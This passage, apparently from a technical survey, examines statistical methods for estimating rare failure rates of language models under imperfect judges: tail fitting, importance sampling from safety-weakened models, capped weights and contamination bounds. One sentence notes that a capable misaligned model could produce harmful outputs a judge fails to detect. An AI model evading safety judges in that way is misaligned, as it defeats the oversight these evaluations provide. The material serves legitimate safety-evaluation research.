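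In *Extremes and robustness*, Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006) argue that robust methods make sense even when extremes are the subject, because a robust fit reduces the weight of values that do not conform to the majority under the assumed model, rather than of all large values. In one of their simulations, 5% of the data came from a cluster of unusually small values, and the robust fit discounted that cluster while keeping the large values at the other end.

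Dell'Aquila and Embrechts analysed Danish fire insurance data containing 109 losses above 10 million kroner. Maximum likelihood gives a shape parameter of 0.50, while the robust fit gives 0.37 because it gives much less weight to some of the largest fires. The level that one in 1,000 of these large losses exceeds is about 437 million kroner under the maximum likelihood fit and about 244 million under the robust fit. Nothing suggests that the largest losses were recording errors, so an insurer who used the robust figure would be treating real fires as exceptions. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts leave that decision to the analyst, who should state it openly.

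Dupuis and Victoria-Feser point out that outliers also bias the usual rules for choosing the threshold, which sets how many of the top values to use. Evaluators therefore need a robust threshold rule as well as a robust fit. The Gumbel-tail method avoids the problem by always using ten points, but ten may be too many or too few for a given test.

### Apparent heavy tails that disappeared

Some researchers have proposed the shape parameter as a separate safety measure, because two models with the same average could differ in how bad their worst outputs are. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested this idea on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion for toxicity between 0 and 1. The tail here is the upper end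 of the distribution of these scores over single outputs, rather than of elicitation probabilities over prompts.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose inputs contained random noise. The estimated shape was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

Sampling error explains the pilot result. In large samples, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. The pilot used the top 5% of scores, so k was 100 and the difference had a standard error of about 0.25. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit, because a curve can fit 100 points well even when its shape is very uncertain.

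Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 1,570 excesses per model, or 31,400 prompts at that threshold. This assumes a shape near zero. At the shapes of about 0.9 in this comparison, the same formula gives about 5,700 excesses.

Another problem in the larger run was that the four models' estimated shapes on the original scores were between 0.91 and 1.21. These values would mean very heavy tails that continue without limit, but the scores cannot exceed 1. Many toxic completions scored just below 1, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted three of the four models poorly.

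Zhou then replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With this change and a threshold at the top 1%, the distribution fitted all four models. The shapes ranged from −0.18 to about zero, so the heavy tails had disappeared. The score in the Gumbel-tail method removes the limits at 0 and 1 in a similar way.

Transforming the scores cannot recover distinctions that the classifier did not make. Detoxify gave 0.9951 to a profane complaint about a football club's results and 0.9956 to a murder scene. A small difference between its highest scores may therefore be a poor guide to which output is worse.

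The choice of threshold nearly produced another false result. With the threshold at the top 3%, one pair of models differed in shape by 0.139, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The difference did not hold at neighbouring thresholds, so Zhou rejected it.

The final comparison is weak evidence that shapes do not differ. Zhou compared shapes only between models with nearly the same average and the same mean over the worst tenth of outputs, and only one pair qualified. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the preset minimum of 0.1, but the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.1 only about 46% of the time.

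### Tail differences in ERRORQUAKE

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reaches a more positive conclusion about tails. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models, and judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. Wang then fitted a law from earthquake research, in which the logarithm of the number of errors at or above a given severity falls linearly with severity, with slope −b. A small b means severe errors are relatively common.

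Based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping 95% intervals for b, compared with 31 pairs based on AI judges. In the main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Each extra point of severity therefore makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral.

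That example is weakened by Wang's procedure, which chooses a separate cut-off, or minimum severity, for each model. In the results from AI judges, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all 5,548 errors, from severity 0.5 upwards, but Ministral's to only the 231 errors at 2.5 or above. DeepSeek's slope therefore describes mostly minor errors, while Ministral's describes only serious ones. Larger models had heavier tails with separate cut-offs, but lighter tails with a common cut-off of 1.5.

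The cut-offs alone do not explain the differences, because some remained when every model had the same cut-off. Between 22 and 38 pairs differed at cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.5, although only two did at 3.0. If all the slopes were equal, chance would produce about one such pair. Errors by the AI judges are a more serious concern. An audit found that 33.5% of the answers they rated 2.0 deserved a lower rating, compared with 13.7% for human raters. The number of differing pairs ranged from 7 to 58, depending on how Wang combined the two judges' ratings.

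The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Zhou and Wang match models on different quantities. Zhou compares tail shapes only between models that match in both their average and the size of their worst outputs, whereas Wang matches only the error rate. A straight line on Wang's scale is an exponential tail, with ξ fixed at zero, so b describes the tail's scale, not its shape. Many of Wang's pairs might fail Zhou's requirement of equal tail size. Wang's results show that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, which is compatible with Zhou's failure to find extra information in ξ.

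Errors were also common in Wang's data, occurring in 50% to 66% of answers, so most models had over 100 serious errors to fit. A test for rare failures may have only a few.

Wang also tested whether the slope can forecast severe errors, by fitting it to easy questions and predicting the number of errors at severity 3 or above on hard ones. Of the 21 predictions, 4 were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low by more than that. The slopes were about the same on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on deployment prompts that differ in kind from the test prompts. If users' prompts are harder or more hostile than the evaluator's, a forecast could be too low in the same way, even with a perfect judge and a well-fitted tail.

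## Importance-weighted estimates and the influence of one label

Forecasts of a model's worst behaviour need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and importance sampling can measure small probabilities efficiently. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each output to correct for the alteration. If the judge is accurate, this can avoid most of the sampling that direct counting needs. An inaccurate judge makes the estimate converge to the apparent rate, and one false flag can outweigh hundreds of correct ones. Limiting the weights removes such flags, but it also removes real failures that the altered model seldom produces.

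### Sampling where failures are common

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. The altered model is usually the original with its safety training partly undone. The importance weight of an output is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). After drawing k outputs from the altered model, the evaluator computes

estimated θ = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) × yᵢ,

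where yᵢ is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it is not. The altered model writes x with probability q(x), and multiplying by the weight turns this into p(x), so the estimate is unbiased. The only condition is that the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose the original model fails 0.1% of the time and the altered model 50% of the time, and the two are otherwise identical. Every failure then has a weight of 0.1%/50%, or 0.002, and every harmless output has a weight of 99.9%/50%, or 1.998. With perfect labels, 1,000 outputs from the altered model give a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about a million outputs for the same standard error.

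Changing one label changes the estimate by w/k, where w is the response's weight and k is the sample size. In a direct sample, every weight is 1, so the change is always 1/k. In an importance-weighted sample, the change can be as large as the largest weight divided by k. The weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to write each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. In a sample of 1,000, flagging that response would raise the estimated failure rate by about 1,700 percentage points. Such responses must be rare in the sample, because the weights average 1.

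### The weight of a false flag

If a judge supplies the labels, the expected value of the estimate is the sum, over all outputs x, of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × (probability that the judge flags x). The q(x) cancels, which leaves the apparent rate, the share of the original model's outputs that the judge would flag. This rate does not depend on how the evaluator altered the model.

With the running example's judge (TPR 90%, FPR 0.5%), 1,000 outputs from the altered model give, on average:

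| Outputs | Number | Weight of each | Flags | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 0.002 | 450 | 0.09 points |
| Harmless | 500 | 1.998 | 2.5 | 0.50 points |

The estimate totals 0.59%, the same as in direct sampling. More than 99% of the flags are correct, but the few false ones account for 85% of the estimate. Each false flag counts as much as 999 correct ones because the original model produces harmless outputs far more often than failures. An audit that checked flags at random, ignoring their weights, would rarely find a false one.

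The oversampling also raises the estimate's standard error to 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for 1,000 outputs drawn directly from the original model. The thousandfold reduction in the number of outputs needed has disappeared, because most of the estimate comes from two or three heavily weighted flags.

Evaluators can check whether one output dominates an estimate by calculating the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight of each output. It equals the number of outputs if all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if a single output has nearly all the weight. Dobi and colleagues report it for Pinterest's measurements, which draw items in proportion to their views and a risk score. Sampling by risk score raised the share of flagged items by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. In a simulation, this kind of sampling narrowed the confidence interval by about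 46%. Raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrower one, because the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample size.

### How well reweighting works on language models

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs per request from altered versions of five open models and compared the estimates with direct counts from 10,000 outputs. On StrongREJECT, the estimates generally matched the direct counts, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The reduction in samples was also large for flattery and invented facts, and greatest where these behaviours were rare.

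The direct counts are a rough standard for the rarest failures, since ten failures in 10,000 outputs are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the direct count was zero. The same judge labelled both samples, as in the forecasts for new prompts, so the agreement does not show that the judge's labels are correct. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge fails to detect.

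Some of their estimates are so small that even a nearly perfect judge's errors could invalidate them. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. If the judge wrongly flagged one in a billion of Phi-4's ordinary answers, the apparent rate would be about 200 times that estimate. A sample of a few hundred outputs would almost never include one of those false flags, so most estimates would be far below the apparent rate, and the rare estimate that included one would be far above it.

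*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) later reported larger errors from applying the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 outputs per run. Averaged over five runs, the estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. For illegal goods, about four outputs per run were failures, but their effective number was 1.0, so one failure accounted for almost the whole estimate.

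This test may reflect a poorly chosen altered model more than a flaw in the method. For disinformation, the altered model failed in 2.3% of outputs and the original in 2.6%, so the alteration had not made failures more common. Direct sampling with the same number of outputs (1,024) would have had a typical error of about 19%.

Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of a failure after sampling. On a small story-writing model, the reweighted estimate was within 3% of the direct count under the original definition of a toxic story. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low. The altered model concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely wrote the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who corrects an overly lenient judge could have the same problem, since relabelling old samples cannot add failures that the altered model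 did not write. Liu and colleagues' own method draws only from the original model and allocates more samples to promising beginnings. Its errors under the broader definition were between 1% and 14%.

In extreme cases, the sample contains no failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in small models. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as zero. An unbiased estimator that usually returns zero must occasionally return a value far above the true probability.

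### Extrapolating the failure rate

Reichherzer and colleagues offer a second way to use the altered model's outputs. Their method, ALE, alters the model by an adjustable amount and relies on an empirical regularity: over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line with the size of the alteration. The evaluator measures the failure rate P and the slope s of this line at one point, then extends the line back over the distance Δ to the original model:

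estimated θ = P × exp(−Δ × s).

The evaluator can compute both P, which is the share of failures, and the slope from one labelled batch. For the slope, the evaluator uses the model's token probabilities to compute how fast the log-probability of each failure in the batch rises with the alteration, then averages these rates over the failures.

A false flag has much less influence on the extrapolated estimate than on a reweighted one, because it counts as only one item in the ordinary average used to calculate the slope. Suppose the altered model fails 12% of the time and extrapolation gives exactly the original model's failure rate of 0.1%. In a batch of 1,000, one false flag on a typical harmless output raises the extrapolated estimate by about 5% of its value, whereas it raises the reweighted estimate by 0.11 percentage points, more than doubling it.

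The method works even when the judge has a constant false-positive rate. With the judge from the running example, the extrapolated estimate is 0.12%, compared with 0.59% from reweighting. At a failure rate of 12%, about 96% of the flags are correct, so false flags barely affect the slope. The apparent rate of the original model levels off at the judge's false-positive rate, but the extrapolated line continues below it.

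This protection depends on the line being straight. Suppose all the flags are correct and the original model's true failure rate is 0.59%, because some failures do not become rarer as the alteration shrinks. The labels are the same as before, so the estimate is still 0.12%, which is about five times too low.

#### Results on code

The tests of ALE used versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write more secure code, with automatic checks as the judge. Reichherzer and colleagues compared estimates from batches of 1,024 labelled outputs with large direct counts for 41 failure rates. Of the extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. On short expressions, extrapolating and reweighting the same batch were about equally accurate, with median errors of about 35%. On whole functions, each method had some large misses, as these ratios of estimate to direct count show:

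| Failure being measured | Direct count | Extrapolated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption, later version | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Weak encryption, earlier version | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Unsafe file loading, version 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Unsafe file loading, version 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |

Reweighting gave poor estimates when the altered model rarely produced the tested version's failures. The estimate was far too low if none of these failures appeared in the batch, but a single one could make it far too high because of its large weight, as happened for version 8 of the file-loading task. In a separate experiment, one output supplied 99.1% of a reweighted estimate. With a slightly larger alteration, that output did not appear in the new batch, and the estimate was 283 times too low.

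The file-loading results also depend on what counts as a failure. All the failures in the direct counts for versions 8 and 9 used the safe loading function and failed the security test because they did not handle an error. Reichherzer and colleagues note that this does not demonstrate unsafe loading. An evaluator interested only in unsafe loading would therefore treat these labels as false flags. The direct count for version 8 would then be zero in 50,000, which puts the true rate below about 0.006%. The extrapolated estimate of about 0.009% would be too high, and its close match with the original count would be a coincidence.

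The 41 rates exclude a task on which the altered model failed more than half the time, because ALE has a rule against giving an estimate in that case. Without the rule, the extrapolated estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, while the reweighted ones were within 6%. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after drawing the direct counts for this task, so the headline result is somewhat flattering.

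### Capped weights

The standard remedy for extreme weights is to choose a cap c and either reduce every larger weight to c or set it to zero. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) describes both versions. Both give the estimate bounded influence, because no label can move it by more than c/k.

Capping the weights biases the estimate downward. Reducing a weight from w to c removes the fraction 1 − c/w of that output's contribution, and a failure's contribution is never negative, so the expected estimate can only fall. The bias is small if the judge flags few of the outputs whose weights exceed the cap.

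Ionides (2008) introduced truncated importance sampling, which caps each weight at the average weight times the square root of the sample size. The cap guarantees a finite variance, and because it rises with the sample size, the bias disappears in large samples. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives a similar result for trial data and notes that moderate truncation reduces the mean squared error most in small samples.

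Ionides's cap is too high to deal with false flags. For 1,000 outputs with an average weight of 1, it is about 32, which still lets one label move the estimate by 3.2 percentage points. In the running example, no weight exceeds 2, so the cap has no effect.

In that example, real failures have a weight of 0.002 and false flags a weight of 1.998. A much lower cap of 0.02 gives an average estimate of 0.095%, almost equal to the true 0.1%, and the evaluator doesn't need gold labels or the FPR. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the weight shows whether the original model is more or less likely than the altered model to produce an output. The cap works here because the altered model is more likely than the original to produce each of the real failures.

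#### One flag with two explanations

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 outputs from an altered model, and the judge flags 401 of them. Of these, 400 are correct and have a weight of 0.0025 each, so together they contribute 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The last flag has a weight of 4 and contributes 0.4 points.

| Method | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.500% |
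| Ionides's cap, about 32 | 0.500% |
| Larger weights reduced to 0.05 | 0.105% |
| Weights above 0.05 set to zero | 0.100% |

The last flag might be on a kind of harmless answer that the judge always mislabels as a failure, such as a refusal that describes the danger in detail. This kind makes up 0.4% of the original model's outputs and 0.1% of the altered model's, so its weight is 4. In that case the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the low cap corrects a fivefold overestimate by removing a false flag.

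The flag might instead mark a real failure of a kind that the alteration makes rarer. For example, the original model might sometimes give dangerous medical advice in a cautious tone, while the altered model seldom writes cautiously. If such answers make up 0.4% of the original's outputs and 0.1% of the altered model's, the weight is again 4. The true failure rate is now 0.5%, but the same cap removes a real failure, so the estimate is just over a fifth of the true rate.

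The labels and weights are identical in both cases, as with the earlier prompt for which 40 of 50 answers were flagged. The effective sample size reveals the problem only if the sample includes the flagged output with the large weight. In that case, the 401 flagged outputs have an effective sample size of 1.6. But 37% of samples would contain no output of this kind. The other 400 flagged outputs would then have an effective sample size of 400, and the estimate would be 0.1% and look very precise.

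Orenstein (2018), in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Winsorized Importance Sampling*, uses the data to choose the cap, picking the lowest one at which the estimate agrees, within sampling error, with the estimates at all higher caps. This guarantees, with high probability, only that the error is at most 4.25 times the smallest sum of bias and sampling error among the caps considered. In a path-counting problem with a poor sampling distribution, the rule cut the mean squared error by a factor of more than eight.

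In the example above, a single heavily weighted flag moves the estimate by about one standard error, because it supplies nearly all of the variance. If the tolerance is twice the average standard error of the two estimates being compared, the cap of 0.05 passes Orenstein's rule whether the flag is real or false.

A low cap can reduce the mean squared error even when the heavily weighted failure is real, just as robust fits could with few prompts. However, its bias always makes the model look safer. Parulekar and Liu found that penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates reversed the ranking of two other estimators.

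### Median-of-means and smoothed weights

Median-of-means limits the influence of heavy labels without a cap. The evaluator divides the outputs at random into blocks, computes the weighted estimate in each block, and takes the median. A few heavy flags can distort only the blocks they fall into. In the example with 401 flags, ten blocks of 100 outputs give nine estimates near 0.1% and one near 4.1%, so the median is about 0.1%. That estimate is right if the heavy flag is false, but five times too low if the flag is real.

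*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) surveys the theory, which assumes only a finite variance. The mean of a block of k/b outputs is within 2σ × √(b/k) of the true value with probability at least 3/4, where σ is the standard deviation of one output's contribution. The median of the b block means can be further off only if at least half of the block means are, which has probability at most exp(−b/8). With 24 blocks, this bound is about 5%.

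The guarantee is too loose for rare failures. If the heavy flag is real, σ is about 0.13, and the theorem allows an error of 3.9 percentage points around a true rate of 0.5%. An estimate of 0.1% is well within that bound.

The median is biased because the block estimates are skewed. If most blocks contain no heavy failure, the median leaves out the heavy failures that do occur, while the mean counts them in full. Larger blocks reduce this bias but also weaken the protection against false flags. With the running example's judge and 1,000 outputs in ten blocks, the 2.5 expected false flags usually affect fewer than half of the blocks, and the median is about 0.09%. With 10,000 outputs in ten blocks, each block contains about 2.5 false flags, and the median is about 0.5%.

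The result also depends on which outputs fall into which block. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) proposes a smoother version, which takes the median of many randomly reweighted means.

Smoothing the weights causes less bias than capping them. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 in a sample of 1,000. They replace each of these weights with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, and let none exceed the largest original weight. They consider the estimate unreliable when the fitted shape parameter is above 0.7.

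Smoothing addresses unstable weights and usually ignores the labels, so a false flag on an output with a typical weight keeps nearly all its influence. In the example, if a weight of 4 is typical of the harmless outputs, the smoothed estimate stays close to 0.5%.

The evaluator can also limit the weights before sampling, without adding bias, by drawing some outputs from the original model. If half the outputs come from that model and the weights use the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. The heavy flag's weight falls from 4 to 1.6, and the standard error falls from 0.40 to 0.25 percentage points. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at each token, which keeps every weight finite but sets no useful limit for long outputs. Both kinds of mixing leave the expected value unchanged, so with an imperfect judge the estimate still converges to the apparent rate.

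## What no estimator can recover from mislabelled data

In several of the examples above, two different failure rates could explain the same labels. An evaluator who can put a limit on the share of wrong labels can calculate the range of failure rates that fit the observed flags before choosing an estimator. When failures are rare, this range often starts at zero, and collecting more outputs does not narrow it, though further assumptions about the errors can. If the sample contains only a few failures, however, chance may affect the estimate more than mislabelling does, and a robust estimator may then lose more in precision than it gains from protection against wrong labels.

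### The failure rates that fit the labels

Huber's contamination model supposes that every observation is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q.

P is the distribution that the evaluator wants to learn about, and Q can be any distribution at all. For yes-or-no labels, a draw from P is a flag with probability θ, and a draw from Q is a flag with some unknown probability r. The apparent rate, written q here, is therefore (1 − ε)θ + εr. Solving for θ gives

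θ = (q − εr) / (1 − ε).

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, θ can be anything from (q − ε)/(1 − ε) to q/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.

This range assumes that contamination is unrelated to the truth, so that it affects failures and harmless outputs at the same rate. Without that assumption the range is wider. If we know only that at most a share ε of the labels are wrong, the failure rate can be anywhere from q − ε, when a share ε of the labels are all false flags, to q + ε, when the same share are all missed failures.

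Both ranges come from *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995), an article in the economics journal *Econometrica*. An earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), contains a proof that neither range can be any narrower without further information. Here are the ranges for the running example, in which the judge flags 0.59% of outputs:

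| Share ε | Errors unrelated to the truth | Arbitrary errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.49% to 0.59% | 0.49% to 0.69% |
| 0.3% | 0.29% to 0.59% | 0.29% to 0.89% |
| 0.5% | 0.09% to 0.59% | 0.09% to 1.09% |
| 0.6% | 0 to 0.59% | 0 to 1.19% |
| 10% | 0 to 0.66% | 0 to 10.59% |

When ε is 0.6% and the errors can be arbitrary, the labelled data are compatible with a model that never fails and with one that fails twelve times as often as the model in the example. The table ignores sampling error, which would widen the ranges by about 0.05 percentage points at each end for 100,000 outputs.

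The share ε means something different in each column. For arbitrary errors, it is the share of labels that are wrong, about 0.51% in the running example. For errors unrelated to the truth, it is the share of labels that come from Q, many of which may be right by chance. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, explains that this version of the model requires both failures and harmless outputs to get the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. The judge in the example misses 10% of failures, so ε must be at least 10%, even though only about one label in 200 is wrong.

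Horowitz and Manski define the identification breakdown point as the largest ε at which the range still excludes both 0 and 1. For a rate q, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is 0.59% in the example. By comparison, the ordinary breakdown point of the median is about one half.

Data errors obscure the rate of a common event much less than that of a rare one. Horowitz and Manski applied their ranges to American household incomes in 1989, where the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. In the published data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share lies between 44.8% and 58.6% if missing answers were unrelated to income, and between 39.4% and 63.6% if they were related to it. A similar share of arbitrary errors would leave a failure rate near 0.1% almost completely undetermined.

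Wrong labels could also account for an apparent difference between models. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and its predecessor 73 times. If it missed 20 failures by Astra and wrongly flagged its predecessor 20 times, the true counts would be 54 and 53, and Astra would be no better.

Sometimes the evaluator knows which labels are unusable, for example because the judge returned no verdict. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses the Horowitz–Manski range for this case in medical trials. The range for the difference between two treatments is as wide as the sum of their shares of unusable outcomes. Suppose two AI models fail on 0.1% and 0.2% of the outputs with usable labels, and 0.5% of each model's labels are unusable. The first model's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.6 percentage points lower than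 the second's to 0.4 points higher.

Horowitz and Manski conclude that researchers should report such ranges instead of a robust point estimate. A range requires a stated limit on ε. A robust estimate does not, but they argue that without such a limit, nobody can say how biased it might be. They also quote a standard textbook's view that routine data normally contain 1% to 10% gross errors. At 1%, the arbitrary-error range in the running example is 0 to 1.59%.

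### The error that more data cannot reduce

Suppose ε is 0.1%, and consider two AI models. The first never fails, but all its contaminated labels are flags. The second fails about 0.1001% of the time, and all its contaminated labels are passes. Both have the same apparent failure rate, 0.1%. No estimator can distinguish them, so its error is at least 0.05 percentage points for at least one of them, however large the sample.

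Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, generalise this argument. They study the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference between the two rates. Under broad conditions, the minimax error is about as large as the usual sampling error or ε, whichever is greater. Only the sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

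Chen, Gao and Ren's estimator reaches this limit without needing ε as an input. It runs a tournament between candidate distributions. For each pair, it finds the event whose probability differs most between the two and favours the candidate whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. Chen, Gao and Ren also point out that nobody can estimate ε from the data when Q is unrestricted. An evaluator therefore needs outside evidence about how many labels are wrong.

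The tournament is unnecessary for categorical data. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) shows that estimating each category's probability by its observed share gives an expected total variation error of at most √(s/n) + 2ε, where n is the number of observations and s the number of categories with nonzero true probability. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, even when ε is known. The bound holds even when an adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which observations to change.

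They illustrated it with the lengths of sentences in novels by Alexandre Dumas, after replacing about 20% of the sentences with ones by Émile Zola. The error in the observed shares fell at the usual rate only up to a certain sample size.

Their proof that no estimator does better covers three or more categories. For yes-or-no labels, the limit that Cho and colleagues derived for counts per prompt reduces, apart from constant factors, to

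√(θ(1 − θ)/n) + 1/n + ε.

The plain apparent rate achieves this error bound, and the main robust fits return the same rate. With a failure rate θ of 0.1% and a mislabelling rate ε of 0.5%, the ε term exceeds the other two combined after only a few hundred outputs. With ε at 0.01%, it equals the sampling error at about 100,000 outputs, when the sample has 100 failures and 10 wrong labels. As a rough rule, collecting more outputs reduces the error little once the number of wrong labels exceeds the square root of the number of failures.

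#### Relative error

For rare failures, the error matters mainly in proportion to θ. Suppose the sample is so large that the evaluator knows q exactly, and at most a share ε of the labels are wrong in some arbitrary way. If ε is below q, the estimate with the smallest worst-case relative error is

(q² − ε²) / q,

and that worst-case error is ε/q. To guarantee a relative error of at most 10%, the wrong labels must therefore number at most a tenth of the flags. In the running example, the best estimate is 0.15% and the guarantee is only 86%. Once ε reaches q, the guarantee is no better than 100%, and the only estimate that achieves it is zero.

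If wrong labels are as common as failures (ε = θ), the apparent rate q is at most 2θ, so ε/q is at least one half. No estimator, whether maximum likelihood or bounded-influence, can then guarantee a relative error below 50% from the flags and this limit on ε alone, even with unlimited data.

### Intervals when the share of bad labels is unknown

An error margin depends on the contamination rate ε, even though the point estimate may not. If 10% of the labels mark failures, the labels might all be correct and the model fail 10% of the time, or 10% of the labels might be wrong and the model never fail. Cho and colleagues use this example to show that an interval allowing for both cases must run from 0 to 10% at any sample size.

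*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows how much longer a confidence interval must be for bell-curve data when ε is unknown. Ignoring constant factors, an evaluator who knows that all 100,000 observations are clean can report an interval about 0.003 standard deviations long. An evaluator who has the same clean observations but cannot rule out contamination needs an interval about 0.29 standard deviations long. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision when the evaluator estimates many quantities at once. In both settings, the loss arises because the interval must remain valid under contamination that the sample may not contain.

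Low failure rates are a partial exception, because the upper end of the interval can still be informative. If the errors are unrelated to the truth and ε is below one half, at least half of all failures get flagged, so a large sample without any flags rules out all but very low failure rates. For such a sample, Cho and colleagues give a 95% interval from 0 to about 14.8/n, or 0.015% for 100,000 outputs. The usual upper limit with perfect labels is about 3/n, a fifth of that.

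When the judge flags some cases, the interval for a low failure rate runs from zero to a multiple of the apparent rate. Because it includes zero, it can show that failures are rare but not that any occur. The upper end is reliable only if the judge catches a reasonable share of failures. Such an interval would have been badly wrong for the batch of drink orders in which the automated check missed every confirmed defect.

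### What extra assumptions buy

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this literature, describes later work that narrows the ranges by assuming more about the errors. An assumption helps more if it separates false flags from real failures.

#### Errors in one direction

If the judge never misses a failure, every wrong label is a false flag, and the arbitrary-error range shrinks to the interval from q − ε to q. In the running example with ε at 0.6%, this is 0 to 0.59%. If instead the judge never raises a false flag, the range is 0.59% to 1.19%. Either assumption halves the width of the range, but only the second rules out a failure rate of zero.

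Knowing the direction of the errors helps much more with measurements on a continuous scale. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, give the example of pollution sensors around a city. Most record the background level, but some sit near a local source and read too high. These errors distort the low readings less than the high ones, so an estimator that takes a low quantile and corrects for its position does better than the median. With 10,000 contaminated readings among 100,000, the worst-case error is about 2.6 times smaller than under Huber's model, ignoring constants. The background level can be estimated even when most sensors read too high.

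Yes-or-no labels have no undisturbed lower end to use in this way. If contaminated labels are assumed to be flags at least as often as clean ones, then r is at least θ. This assumption lowers the upper limit in Huber's model from q/(1 − ε) to q (from 0.594% to 0.590% in the example) and leaves the lower limit at zero.

#### Limits on the judge's error rates

*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) uses the probabilities of each kind of error instead of a single ε. Suppose the evaluator in the running example knows that the judge's TPR is at least 80% and that its FPR is between 0.4% and 0.55%. Putting the extreme values into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate between 0.04% and 0.24%. This range is a sixth as wide as the range from 0 to 1.19%, and it excludes zero. Most of the improvement comes from the limits on the FPR.

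An evaluator may be able to find such limits without gold labels. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) uses a variable that changes the true rate but not the chance of misreporting. When a judge labels a model's outputs, this variable could be the amount of safety training the model received. Suppose the judge flags failures at least as often as harmless outputs. If it flags 0.52% of outputs from a very cautious version of the model, its FPR is at most 0.52%. If it flags 85% of outputs from a version without safety training, its TPR is at least 85%. Together, these limits put the original model's failure rate between 0.07% and 0.69%.

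This method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every version, but Fiedler's comparison of two models showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. A very cautious model may also write more refusals that discuss the danger, which could change the judge's false positive rate on that model's answers.

#### A known pattern in the data

Assumptions about how the outcome varies can help even more. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers a linear regression in which contamination affects only the random noise around the line, and the contaminated noise can take any form. A large enough sample then gives the correct coefficients even when ε is close to 1.

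The logistic curve in the three-group example played a similar role, but it helped only if it had the right shape.

### Outliers beyond the range of the good data

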